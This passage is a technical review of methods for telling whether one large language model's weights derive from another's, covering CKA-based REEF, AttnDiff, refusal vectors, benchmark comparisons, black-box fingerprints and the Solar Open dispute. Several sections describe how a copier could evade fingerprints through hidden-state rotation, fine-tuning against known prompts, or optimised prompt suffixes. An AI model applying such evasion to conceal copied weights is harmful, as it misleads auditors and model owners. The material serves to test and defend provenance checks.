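| B | 4, 0, −4 | 0, 0, 0 | −4, 0, 4 | 8 |
| C | 1, −2, 1 | −2, 4, −2 | 1, −2, 1 | 6 |

For A and B, the score is (4 + 4 + 4 + 4) / (2 × 8) = 1, because both models put the first and third inputs at opposite ends and the second halfway between. For A and C, the score is (1 − 1 − 1 + 1) / (2 × 6) = 0, because model C puts the first and third inputs in the same place and the second far away. With only one number per input, linear CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation, as *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* points out.

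Centring matters because a model's hidden states often share a large component. Without centring, this component would make most entries large and positive, and any two models would look alike. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012), an early paper on the measure, found that alignment without centring was a poor predictor of how well a kernel performed.

### What REEF's theorem covers

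Zhang and colleagues prove that CKA stays the same if someone re-orders the positions of the hidden state or multiplies the whole hidden state by a positive number. The same proof works for any rotation R:

(XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

Multiplying X by a number c multiplies every entry of K by c², which cancels in the last step.

The theorem's phrase "column-wise scaling" could suggest a different factor for each position, but the formula and proof allow only one factor per model. Suppose a model's hidden states have two positions, with the values (−1, 0, 1) in the first and (1, −2, 1) in the second. Multiplying only the first position by ten lowers CKA with the original from 1 to 0.34. In an ordinary language model, this scaling would also change the replies, because each layer divides the hidden state by its overall size. Rotation and uniform scaling don't change the replies in this way, and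 CKA stays the same under both.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves, for a simplified kind of network, that two networks can compute the same function and still have a CKA close to zero. Rescaling features, duplicating them or adding redundant ones changes how much features influence the score. A low score therefore does not prove that two models are independent.

A high score doesn't prove derivation either. REEF's theorem is about altered copies of one model, and it doesn't imply that independent models will score low.

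### Linear and Gaussian kernels

Zhang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian kernel, which fills the table with

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between two hidden states and σ is a chosen width. The value is 1 for identical hidden states and approaches 0 as they move apart, so pairs much further apart than σ barely count. Setting σ in proportion to the median distance makes the score independent of the model's overall scale.

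The choice of kernel can change the score. Each of model C's numbers is three times the square of model A's corresponding number, minus two. The linear kernel doesn't detect this nonlinear relation, so A and C score 0. With a Gaussian kernel whose σ equals the median distance, they score 0.26.

Zhang and colleagues found little difference between the two kernels for fingerprinting, with derived models scoring above 0.95 under both. They chose the linear kernel because it is faster. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes the linear kernel as the almost universal choice for CKA.

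### REEF's results on derived models

The main experiments used 200 TruthfulQA items and Llama 2-7B as the source model. At layer 18, derived models scored 0.997 on average and independent models 0.222, so the remaining tests used that layer. The table compares REEF with HuRef's invariant terms on four heavily changed descendants.

| Derived model | Change to Llama 2-7B | REEF | HuRef's invariant terms |
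|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Trained on 500 billion more tokens | 0.9947 | 0.2550 |
| Llemma-7B | Trained on 700 billion more tokens | 0.9962 | 0.2257 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Pruned, then trained further | 0.9676 | 0.3512 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | Pruned, then trained further | 0.9701 | 0.4580 |

REEF could still identify models with 90% of their parameters pruned, though such models predict text very poorly. EvoLLM-JP-7B averages the weights of three models, and REEF gave it similarity scores of 0.94 to 0.96 with them.

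Zhang and colleagues' figures for HuRef are probably too low. HuRef's invariant terms should not change when someone re-orders a model, and they measured similarities of 0.98 and 0.99 for re-ordered copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B. For Llama 2-7B they measured only 0.19, which suggests a fault in the calculation. *AttnDiff* reports 0.51 for HuRef's terms on Llemma, compared with their 0.23. REEF still outperforms HuRef on Llemma, but by less than it first appeared.

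Zhang and colleagues also tested REEF on FuseLLM-7B, which combines Llama 2-7B, OpenLLaMA-7B and MPT-7B by learning from their output probabilities. REEF's scores were 0.9996 with Llama 2, 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT, and they count all three as successful identifications. But the cosine similarity of FuseLLM's raw weights is 0.9997 with Llama 2's and close to zero with the other two models', because FuseLLM's weights came from Llama 2 and it was distilled from the others.

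FuseLLM's two lower scores, with OpenLLaMA and MPT, do not show distillation. CKA is a cosine, so each score corresponds to an angle between two tables. FuseLLM is 1.6° from Llama 2 and 47.8° from OpenLLaMA. If Zhang and colleagues used the same inputs and layer throughout, Llama 2 must be between 46.2° and 49.4° from OpenLLaMA, so these two independent models must score between 0.65 and 0.69 with each other. The same calculation gives 0.60 to 0.64 for Llama 2 and MPT. Yet Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere that independent models, including MPT-7B, score below 0.5 with Llama 2.

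The results for FuseChat-7B, a similar combination of chat models, are unusable. The scores for its three sources, 0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991, are identical to those of the three Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B models in the pruning test, almost certainly because of a copying error. The same scores appear in both Zhang and colleagues' 2024 preprint and the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The claim that only REEF could identify FuseChat's sources therefore has no support.

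### High scores between independent models

An experiment in REEF suggests that independently trained models can score high. Zhang and colleagues trained a model from scratch on the same 57 billion tokens as the existing model 1.5-Pints, but changed the order of the data and some training settings. A fine-tune of the new model scored 0.99 to 1.00 with the version it came from, and 0.76 to 0.79 with the original 1.5-Pints. The researchers call this a success because the true source scored higher. But the true source of a suspect model may not be available for comparison, and then a score of 0.76 could be mistaken for a match.

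Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, give two reasons for high scores. The first is a statistical bias. They generated two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 200 inputs and 8,192 numbers per input, and CKA was 0.976. The diagonal of each table compares every input with itself. With thousands of random numbers per input, the diagonal entries are much larger than the rest, and they occupy the same places in both tables. For n inputs and d numbers per input, random data scores about

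d / (d + n)

which is 8,192 / 8,392 = 0.976 here. A corrected version of CKA leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the other terms, and it reduced the score to 0.001.

The second reason is that independently trained models can arrange inputs in similar ways. Tang and colleagues compared seven models from five developers, including Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 200 TruthfulQA items. Even with the correction, every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80. When the team replaced the trained weights with random ones, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training accounts for much of the similarity. This may be because the models learn to predict similar text.

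The researchers then applied REEF's layer-18 test to the base and instruction-tuned versions of all seven models. Derived pairs scored higher on average than independent pairs, but the ranges overlapped. After correction, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7B and only 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version. In a larger test, REEF scored all 672 independent pairs above 0.5, the threshold the researchers took from earlier work.

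Other researchers found lower scores. *FNF* (2026) reports scores of 0.37 and 0.42 between Llama 2-7B-Chat and two models with the same architecture trained from scratch on other data. None of the 33 independent models that the AttnDiff team tested scored above 0.5. Most of the low scores involve Llama 2 and other models from 2023, whereas Tang and colleagues mainly used newer ones. Newer models may be more alike because their developers use more similar data, but differences in how the teams ran the test could also explain the gap.

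Shared training data can matter more to measured similarity than shared weights. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models with a different, token-based measure. The group of model pairs with the highest average similarity had the same training data but no weights in common.

### The choice of inputs and layer

REEF's scores also depend on the inputs. Zhang and colleagues measured a gap of about 0.8 between derived and independent models on TruthfulQA, but only about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) found in *SELF* that REEF wrongly flagged many independent models, depending on the dataset. A threshold chosen for one dataset and layer may therefore be wrong for another. An investigator should choose the dataset and layer before seeing any scores, because a claimant could otherwise keep trying datasets until two unrelated models looked alike.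 The investigator should then test many independent models under the same conditions.

Even with a correctly set threshold, the comparison mainly identifies a model's family. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), Zeng, Chen and Wu used REEF to look for the direct parents of 22 models among 19 candidates. REEF separated different families well but ranked the true parent first for only 15 models, because siblings and ancestors also have similar representations.

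Tang and colleagues try to solve the problem by measuring how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. For each input, their method, TrFP, computes how far each layer moves the hidden state relative to its current size:

|hₗ₊₁ − hₗ| / |hₗ|

It also records how this ratio changes between layers and how far the hidden state has moved since the first layer. Rotating the hidden state doesn't change any of these lengths. TrFP then subtracts the average over all inputs, which leaves only the differences between inputs, and compares the results by cosine similarity. It correctly classified all 98 derived and 672 independent pairs in the larger test. But these pairs all come from seven model families, so the result is weaker evidence of a low error rate than one would expect from the number of pairs.

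### Deliberate attempts to lower the score

Zhang and colleagues tried to evade REEF by fine-tuning OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. Adding a similarity penalty to ordinary training did not reduce the model's similarity to the original. Training on the penalty alone did, but the model could then only repeat words, such as "and and and". They concluded that a copier cannot evade REEF without ruining the model.

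The experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion. It used only LoRA, not full fine-tuning, on one small model, and the penalty applied to the model's output scores rather than the hidden states that REEF compares.

A later paper, AttnDiff, reports that internal representations can drift after preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's choices between replies. In the paper's tests, REEF missed eight of 36 derivatives of Llama 2-7B at a threshold of 0.5. Such misses can happen without anyone trying to evade REEF, so a deliberate attempt could plausibly cause more.

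### AttnDiff and shifts in attention

AttnDiff looks at how a model's attention maps change when one word of a prompt changes. The method has five steps:

1. Write 60 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". The pairs cover six subjects, including code, medicine and safety.
2. Run the model on both prompts and record the attention map of every head in every layer.
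3. Subtract the first prompt's map from the second's.
4. Keep the three largest singular values of each difference, which measure how strongly attention shifted.
5. List these values for every pair of prompts, and compare the two models' lists with CKA.

In a prompt with two tokens, the first can attend only to itself, so its row in the attention map is always (1, 0). If the second token's row changes from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.6), the difference between the two maps has the rows (0, 0) and (−0.3, 0.3), and its only non-zero singular value is about 0.42. Llama 2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every pair of prompts gives 3,072 values, three per head.

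Function-preserving transformations don't change the score. Rotating the hidden state, or changing Q and K in ways that cancel out, leaves the attention maps the same, and reordering the heads only reorders the list.

With the subtraction, CodeLlama and Llemma both scored about 0.99 for similarity to Llama 2, but their scores fell to 0.51 and 0.29 when the team used ordinary attention maps instead. Pruned descendants also scored at least 0.98 with the subtraction, and merged models scored at least 0.95 against the models whose weights they contained.

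Across the 36 derived and 33 independent models, AttnDiff's AUC was 0.9883 and REEF's was 0.9867. The difference amounts to about two of the 1,188 possible pairs, so the two methods performed equally well. Neither threshold below avoids both kinds of error:

| AttnDiff threshold | Derived models found | Independent models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 36 of 36 | 8 of 33 |
| 0.90 | 28 of 36 | 0 of 33 |

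Tang and colleagues got worse results with AttnDiff. Independent pairs scored 0.75 on average, and 71% of them scored above 0.5. The bias in CKA may contribute, because AttnDiff uses few inputs and many values for each. Random data with 60 inputs and 3,072 values for each would score about 0.98. Real attention shifts are not random, so the bias should be smaller for them, but the AttnDiff team found that independent models scored misleadingly high with 15 pairs of prompts or fewer.

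The team also tested what happens when a copier knows some of the prompts and trains a model to suppress its attention shifts on them. In the copier's most successful case, similarity fell from 0.99 to 0.74 on the known prompts but stayed at 0.99 on a fresh set. An investigator should therefore keep some prompts secret. The test covered only one pair of models and a short training run.

### Refusal vectors

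Most chat models learn to refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the hidden state. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) uses that direction as a fingerprint.

They run a model on about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts and average the last token's hidden state for each group. The refusal vector at a given layer is

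r = (harmful average − harmless average) / |harmful average − harmless average|

If the harmful average is (3, 5) and the harmless average is (0, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). Xu and Sheng average these vectors over the middle 90% of layers, rescale the result to length 1, and compare models by cosine similarity.

Quantised models had a similarity of at least 0.97 to their sources, fine-tuned models 0.68 to 0.93, and merged models 0.67 to 0.79. For eight independent models, every similarity was within about 0.03 of zero. In a larger test, the method matched all 76 derived models to the correct family out of six.

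Two models modified to remove refusal behaviour still scored 0.47 and 0.50, far above the independent models. Pruning weakened the fingerprint more. A pruned version of Llama 3.1-8B scored only 0.29 to 0.34 with five other descendants of the same model.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 0.53 to 0.63 with the unpruned descendants. Xu and Sheng attribute its lower similarity to distillation, which they say passes on knowledge without keeping the original weights. But the model's developers started from Llama 3.1-8B's weights and trained them on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Zhang, Xu and Zheng found that its attention weights still closely match those of Llama 3.1-8B, so the similarity correctly indicates derivation.

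The near-zero scores between independent models could arise even if the models refuse in exactly the same way. If their hidden states are randomly oriented relative to each other, as MDIR assumes, their refusal vectors will be nearly perpendicular. This could also explain why a classifier trained on Llama 2 failed on independent models.

Refusal vectors therefore have the weakness that REEF was designed to avoid. A copier could rotate the hidden state and change the vector completely without altering any replies. The cosine formula also cannot directly compare hidden states of different dimensions. An investigator could use the embeddings to undo a rotation, as MDIR does, before comparing the refusal vectors, but Xu and Sheng did not test this.

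## The methods tested side by side

Most results so far come from tests that each method's creators designed themselves, using different models, so the scores are hard to compare. Shao and colleagues ran eight methods on the same collection of models, which they call LeaFBench. They started with seven base models of 1.1 to 14 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 2-7B, Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and TinyLlama-1.1B.

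LeaFBench covers 13 kinds of change to a model. Six alter the weights: instruction tuning, general fine-tuning, fine-tuning with small add-on matrices, quantisation, merging and distillation. The other seven affect only how the model runs: three kinds of system prompt, different sampling settings, retrieved documents, rewritten user prompts, and random noise in the model's output scores.

The benchmark has 149 instances, but only 65 of them have distinct weights. The other 84 are the seven instruction-tuned models under various run-time settings, which matter only for black-box methods.

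LeaFBench groups each distilled model with the model that supplied its starting weights, not with its teacher. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, counts as a descendant of Qwen2.5-14B. A good score on these models therefore doesn't mean that a method can detect distillation.

### Scores on LeaFBench

The table shows the overall results. Zhang and Goldstein added MDIR in 2026 by running it on the benchmark themselves.

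| Method | What it compares | AUC | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDIR | Weights | 1.000 | 100% |
| PDF | Weights | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | Hidden states | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient | Training signals | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| TRAP | Replies | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| Model equality testing | Replies | 0.654 | 35.6% |
| LLMmap | Replies | 0.632 | 39.2% |
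| Sentence embeddings | Replies | 0.581 | 28.2% |

The Gradient method compares statistics of the changes that a training step would make to each model. The sentence-embedding method, a simple baseline devised by Shao and colleagues, compares the average meaning of the models' replies.

Of the four black-box methods, TRAP has the highest AUC but finds the fewest derived models when only 1% of independent models may be wrongly flagged. An auditor worried about false accusations would do better with LLMmap, although it still misses about 60% of derived models.

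For six of the seven base models, HuRef and PDF ranked every derived model above every independent one. The exception was TinyLlama, where HuRef's AUC was 0.937 and PDF's was 0.877. LeaFBench has only seven versions of TinyLlama, so one badly ranked version could explain either figure. On merged models, HuRef scored 0.985 and PDF 1.000, although Liu and colleagues list merging among the changes that usually defeat weight comparisons.

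Yoon and colleagues did not measure how often independent models have similar attention-weight curves, and PDF's result partly fills that gap. PDF even separated the descendants of Qwen2.5-7B from those of Qwen2.5-14B, two models from the same developer and generation. But fine-tuned and quantised copies probably have almost the same curves as their sources, so grouping them by source is fairly easy. The benchmark contains no upcycled models, so it is little help in interpreting an intermediate score like Pangu's 0.927.

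REEF had its lowest AUC, 0.750, with Llama 2-7B, the model its creators used in their main experiments. That figure would result if six of the eight Llama 2 versions scored above every independent model and the other two scored below them all. The AUC that Shao and colleagues report for false positive rates up to 5% fits this pattern. Such extreme misses suggest a technical fault with particular files rather than a gradual loss of similarity.

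### Why HuRef's results differ between tests

HuRef did almost perfectly on LeaFBench but poorly in REEF's tests, partly because the derived models were different. REEF's tests used pruned models and models with very long continued pretraining. LeaFBench has no pruned or upcycled models, and most of its fine-tuned models have had far less extra training.

The tests also measured success differently. The REEF paper treats HuRef's low similarities, such as 0.23 for Llemma, as failures. But AUC depends only on how the similarities rank, and the HuRef paper reports similarities of at most 0.032 between independent models, so even 0.23 could be clear evidence of derivation.

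The results are less clear for very long continued pretraining. HuRef ranked the two models in LeaFBench from the heavily retrained Qwen2.5-Coder family above every independent model. But the AWM team found that HuRef's score for Qwen2.5-Coder was barely above the average for independent pairs. The two teams may have adapted HuRef differently. The original version doesn't work on newer models with fewer key and value heads than query heads, so Shao and colleagues repeated the key and value heads until the numbers matched.

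### LLMmap, model equality testing and TRAP

The black-box methods on LeaFBench look for natural differences in models' replies, without planting anything. The three published ones were designed for purposes other than detecting whether one model was derived from another, which helps explain the low scores.

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identifies which model an application uses by sending it eight prompts, including questions about the model's training, and classifying the replies with a neural network. It recognized 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, even under unknown system prompts. Asking for a model's name is unreliable, since one version of Microsoft's Phi-3 gave its name as GPT-4. LLMmap learns to distinguish even closely related versions, so it may classify a fine-tuned copy as a different model.

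Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, check whether an online service is running exactly the model it advertises. They collect many replies to the same prompts from the service and from the genuine model, and count the positions at which two replies have the same token. The test statistic is

d = (average agreement within the genuine replies) + (average agreement within the service's replies) − 2 × (average agreement between the two sets)

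If the averages are 12, 14 and 9 positions, d is 12 + 14 − 18 = 8. For identical models, the three averages should be about equal, so d should be close to zero.

With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test detected quantised or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. It also found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024 differed from the weights Meta had released. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on 1,000 examples, the test distinguished the copy from the original more than half the time after a single pass through the data. This sensitivity is useful to a customer who wants the original model, but an investigator looking for descendants needs a test that still matches a fine-tuned copy to its original.

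*TRAP* (2024) adds a suffix to a request for a random number. The suffix is a string of text that a search program has optimised on the source model. It makes the source model give a chosen number, such as 314, while other models still answer at random. This search made TRAP by far the slowest method on LeaFBench. TRAP took nearly 11,000 seconds on four Qwen2.5-7B models, whereas PDF and REEF took less than 50.

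The black-box methods did worst when the source was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. TRAP's AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 for these models and from 0.78 to 0.89 for instruction-tuned ones, whose replies are more consistent. Model equality testing did no better than guessing on fine-tuned copies, with an AUC of 0.505.

These methods are more useful for checking online services. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied both LLMmap and model equality testing to "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to provide well-known models. Both methods showed that one service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official versions. According to the paper, passing such a test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts used.

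### Newer black-box fingerprints

More recent methods are designed to recognize fine-tuned and quantised copies. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, which appeared at a major language-technology conference in July 2026, ask a model to output a random word and add an optimised suffix. The suffix makes the source model slightly prefer one chosen word to another. If the two words have scores z₁ and z₂, the search minimises

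−log σ(z₁ − z₂) + α × |z₁ − z₂|

where σ is the sigmoid function. The first term pushes z₁ above z₂, and the second keeps the gap small. With α = 0.4, for instance, the total is lowest when the first word is 1.5 times as likely as the second. Such a close choice depends on the details of the source model, so an independent model may well prefer the other word. A further term keeps all other words unlikely, which makes the preference more stable under fine-tuning.

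The full fingerprint has about 300 such prompts. An investigator counts how many of the source model's preferences the suspect model shares and compares the count with a threshold based on the scores of models known to be independent. Hu and colleagues tested five base models and 693 derived ones. Using only the models' replies, they identified 81% to 98% of the derived models and wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of the independent ones.

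The table compares three methods with Llama 3-8B as the source.

| Method | Fine-tuned copies found | False positives | Quantised copies found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 94% | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| LLMmap | 79% | 8% | 33% | 56% |
| TRAP | 60% | 50% | 79% | 59% |

Building the fingerprint takes about 60 GPU-hours, and checking a model using only its replies takes about 30,000 queries. A copier who obtains the prompts and word pairs can evade detection completely by fine-tuning. The false positive rates are also less certain than one would expect from the number of models tested, because all the independent models in the main tests came from four other base models.

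Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, use multiple-choice questions instead, so that differences in wording don't matter. For each question, they choose an answer the source model is unlikely to give and search for a prefix that makes the model give it. Derived models often switch to the same answer. Across four source models, the average AUC was 0.986, compared with 0.793 for TRAP.

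The evidence is weaker than that average suggests. The test used only 20 questions and 19 to 25 suspect models for each source model. For Llama 3-8B, the hardest case, derived models gave the chosen answer to about nine of the 20 questions on average, and independent models to about six. Random guessing would give the chosen answer to five.

Wu and colleagues also trained a Llama 2-7B model on 2,472 answers from Mistral-7B. The AUC for recognizing it as Mistral's student rose from 0.31 to 0.88, which they count as a success. But the student's weights came from Llama 2, so this result would mislead an investigator trying to trace the weights.

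In *DuFFin*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) combine prompts that draw out characteristic reply patterns with prompts that test knowledge. They report a score above 0.99 on an AUC-type measure for variants of four base models. None of these newer methods has a published LeaFBench score, so it is unclear how far they have closed the gap to the white-box methods.

### Finding the right parent

Zeng and colleagues' *Beyond QA Matching* (September 2026), which tested how well REEF finds a model's direct parent, also tested five other methods on the same 22 derived models and 19 candidates.

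| Method | True parent ranked first (of 22) | AUC against other families |
|---|---|---|
| BReF | 22 | 1.000 |
| REEF | 15 | 0.968 |
| Model equality testing | 14 | 0.779 |
| Agreement on multiple-choice answers | 14 | 0.857 |
| ZeroPrint | 7 | 0.714 |
| LLMmap | 5 | 0.703 |

REEF ranked the true parent among its top three candidates in 21 of the 22 cases, so it would be useful for drawing up a shortlist.

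BReF, the paper's own method, measures how small edits to a question change a model's probabilities for the answers A, B, C and D. The edits include adding a space or replacing "Choose" with "Select". For each edit and answer, it computes

r = log(probability after the edit / probability before)

If an edit raises the probability of answer A from 0.50 to 0.60 and lowers that of answer B from 0.30 to 0.20, r is 0.18 for A and −0.41 for B. With 13 edits and four answers, each question gives 52 numbers. BReF selects the 25 questions to which both models react most strongly and compares the two models' numbers by cosine similarity.

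BReF's perfect result depends partly on the settings. It identified all 22 parents using 25 questions, but only 19 using 100 questions, and between 18 and 20 when the answers were in a different order. BReF needs the probabilities of all four answers, which an online service may not provide. The test did not include pruned models or merges with several parents.

### Long conversations

Most black-box tests use short, fresh conversations, but earlier turns can change how a model replies. Tian studied a reseller that runs the advertised model for the first four turns of a conversation and then switches to a cheaper one. A classifier recognized DeepSeek as a substitute for Claude Sonnet 97% of the time when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but 72% when it had taken over from Sonnet and adopted its style. When the substitute was Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from Sonnet's developer,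 detection fell from 87% to 54%.

Long conversations can also cause false alarms. When asked for a random digit, Gemma-3-27B answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. For each of the nine models Tian tried, model equality testing with reference replies from fresh conversations rejected the genuine model in 55% to 100% of tests.

Tian's solution is to send the same conversation to the official model several times and compare its replies with the service's. A scoring program measures how closely each reply resembles the official model's style. Without ties, the result for one turn is

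u = (number of official replies with a lower score + V) / (m + 1)

where m is the number of official replies and V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the service is honest, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

With four official replies, the lowest possible rank only puts u below 0.2, so a single turn is weak evidence. The test adds up −2 log u over several turns. If u is 0.1 in each of four turns, the total is 18.4, above the limit of 15.5 for a 5% false positive rate. In tests on two commercial models, the method caught 81% of substitutions after four turns and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest services. It checks whether a service is running the advertised model rather than whether one model derives from another.

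### Planted and intrinsic fingerprints compared

Shao and colleagues leave backdoor fingerprints and weight watermarks out of LeaFBench because these methods require changes to the source model. Including them would also be difficult in practice. Most of LeaFBench's derived models are existing downloads that other people made from unmarked sources, so researchers would have to mark each base model and then repeat all the fine-tuning, merging and quantisation.

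There appears to be no published test that covers all four families, so any comparison has to combine results from separate experiments. The next table does this, with black-box methods that plant nothing as a fifth row. The letters show how good the evidence is:

- A: the point follows from how the method works, or several teams have confirmed it.
- B: it rests on a few tests, mostly by the method's creators.
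- C: tests disagree, are very small or do not exist.

| Method | Access to the suspect model | Action before release | Cost | Effect on the source model | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor fingerprints | Replies (A) | Required (A) | Often minutes of training and a few queries (B) | Usually small, but large for some designs (B) | Function-preserving transformations (A); fine-tuning and merging in some tests (C) |
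| Weight watermarks | Weights (A) | Required (A) | Seconds to a training run (B) | From rounding errors to a loss of several percentage points (B) | Quantisation and light fine-tuning for most designs (B); long continued pretraining unknown (C) |
| Attention-weight statistics and other weight comparisons | Weights (A) | None (A) | Seconds to minutes (A) | None (A) | Fine-tuning, quantisation and merging (A); pruning, upcycling and long continued pretraining for some methods (B) |
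| Similarity of internal representations | Weights, and both models must run (A) | None (A) | Under a minute for REEF (B) | None (A) | Rotation of the hidden state (A); pruning and continued pretraining (B); fine-tuning in most tests (C) |
| Natural differences in replies | Replies, sometimes with probabilities (A) | None (A) | Eight queries to 60 GPU-hours (B) | None (A) | Function-preserving transformations (A); fine-tuning and quantisation for the newest methods (B) |

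An investigator who has both models' weights should usually start by comparing them, because this takes little compute and has the best supporting evidence. MDIR and PDF are both fast, but MDIR is much harder to evade by rescaling layers. Planted fingerprints are most useful when a developer expects to see only a suspect model's replies, or needs to know which recipient leaked a copy. Weight comparisons cannot identify the leaker if every recipient received the same weights.

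The last column covers only missed copies, not false matches. A method can recognize copies after many changes and still wrongly match independent models, as representation similarity does in some tests.

### False accusations in a large search

Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 unrelated models and five derived ones with a test that has a 1% false positive rate. On average, the test will wrongly flag ten unrelated models, so the share of accusations that are correct is

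(5 × true positive rate) / (5 × true positive rate + 10)

The table applies this formula to three of the LeaFBench results.

| Method | Derived models found (of 5) | Unrelated models flagged | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | 5.0 | 10 | 33% |
| REEF | 3.2 | 10 | 24% |
| TRAP | 1.1 | 10 | 10% |

PDF finds almost every derived model, but two out of three models it flags are not derived, because unrelated models are much more common. Even a test that finds all five derived models would need a false positive rate of about one in 1,800 for 90% of the models it flags to be derived.

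A match is far more convincing when there is already good reason to suspect the model. If other evidence makes copying as likely as not, a match with PDF at the 1% threshold raises the probability to 99% (0.992 / (0.992 + 0.01)). An auditor can therefore screen a large collection with a test that needs little computation, then check the flagged models with a different test. If the second test also has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are unrelated to the first test's, an average of 0.1 of the ten false accusations will remain. The second test would remove fewer if both tests respond to a shared architecture or similar training data.

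These calculations require a known error rate, and LeaFBench is too small to establish one. Its seven base models form only 21 unrelated pairs, and adding fine-tuned copies of them provides little new evidence about unrelated models. Even if a method made no false matches in 21 separate comparisons, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 13% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 130 false accusations in a search of 1,000 unrelated models.

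## What a match proves about derivation and ownership

Anyone who accuses another developer of stealing a model makes five claims at once:

1. The match between the two models is not a coincidence.
2. The models match because they share weights.
3. The suspect model came from the source model, rather than the reverse.
4. The accuser made the source model.
5. No licence or contract allowed the reuse.

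Fingerprints can support the first two claims, sometimes help with the next two, and have no bearing on the last.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| The match is not a coincidence | A measured or calculated false positive rate | A high similarity score |
| The models share weights | MDIR, tests for a shared random start, weight watermarks | Similar replies or similar internal representations |
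| The suspect model came second | Release dates, training records, sometimes duplicated layers | A similarity score, which is the same in both directions |
| The accuser made the source model | Training records, or a planted fingerprint with a dated commitment | An intrinsic fingerprint |
| The reuse was not allowed | Licences, contracts and programme rules | Any fingerprint |

### The Solar Open dispute

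In January 2026, a public accusation in South Korea failed on the first claim. Upstage had built Solar Open 100B, a 100-billion-parameter model, for a government programme that required its five teams to train their models from scratch. On 1 January, Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, wrote that Solar Open came from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* (2026), Ko cited a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights. These are the normalisation gains, one learned multiplier for each position of the hidden state.

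A score of 96.8% is normal for this kind of weight. Developers usually set every gain to 1 before training, and most gains stay positive afterwards. Two lists of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction even if their ups and downs have nothing in common. Take two models with four gains each:

a = (0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 1.2)

b = (0.8, 0.8, 1.2, 1.2)

The products of matching entries add up to 4.00, and each list has a squared length of 4.16, so the cosine similarity is 4.00/4.16 = 0.96. Subtracting the average of 1 from every gain leaves (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2) and (−0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Cosine similarity after subtracting the averages is the ordinary correlation.

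More generally, if the variations in two lists of positive numbers are uncorrelated, their cosine similarity is

cos = 1 / √[(1 + (s₁/m₁)²) × (1 + (s₂/m₂)²)]

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 18% of the average in both lists, the result is 1/(1 + 0.18²) = 0.969. Two unrelated models can therefore easily produce the score that Ko published.

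Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* repeated the comparison using correlations and revised the company's earlier conclusion. The table shows its results for the layer where each pair had the highest cosine similarity. INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE is an independent model from Microsoft.

| Pair | Relation | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
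| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Derived | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Each layer has 4,096 gains, so chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.016 (1/√4096), positive or negative. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM-4.5-Air. The average cosine similarity was 0.950 for layers with the same number and 0.940 for layers with different numbers. If one model had been copied from the other, that gap should be larger.

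Fine-tuning changed over 90% of the gains in INTELLECT-3's first three layers, but only by tiny amounts, so the correlation was still perfect.

### Upstage's reply and the outcome

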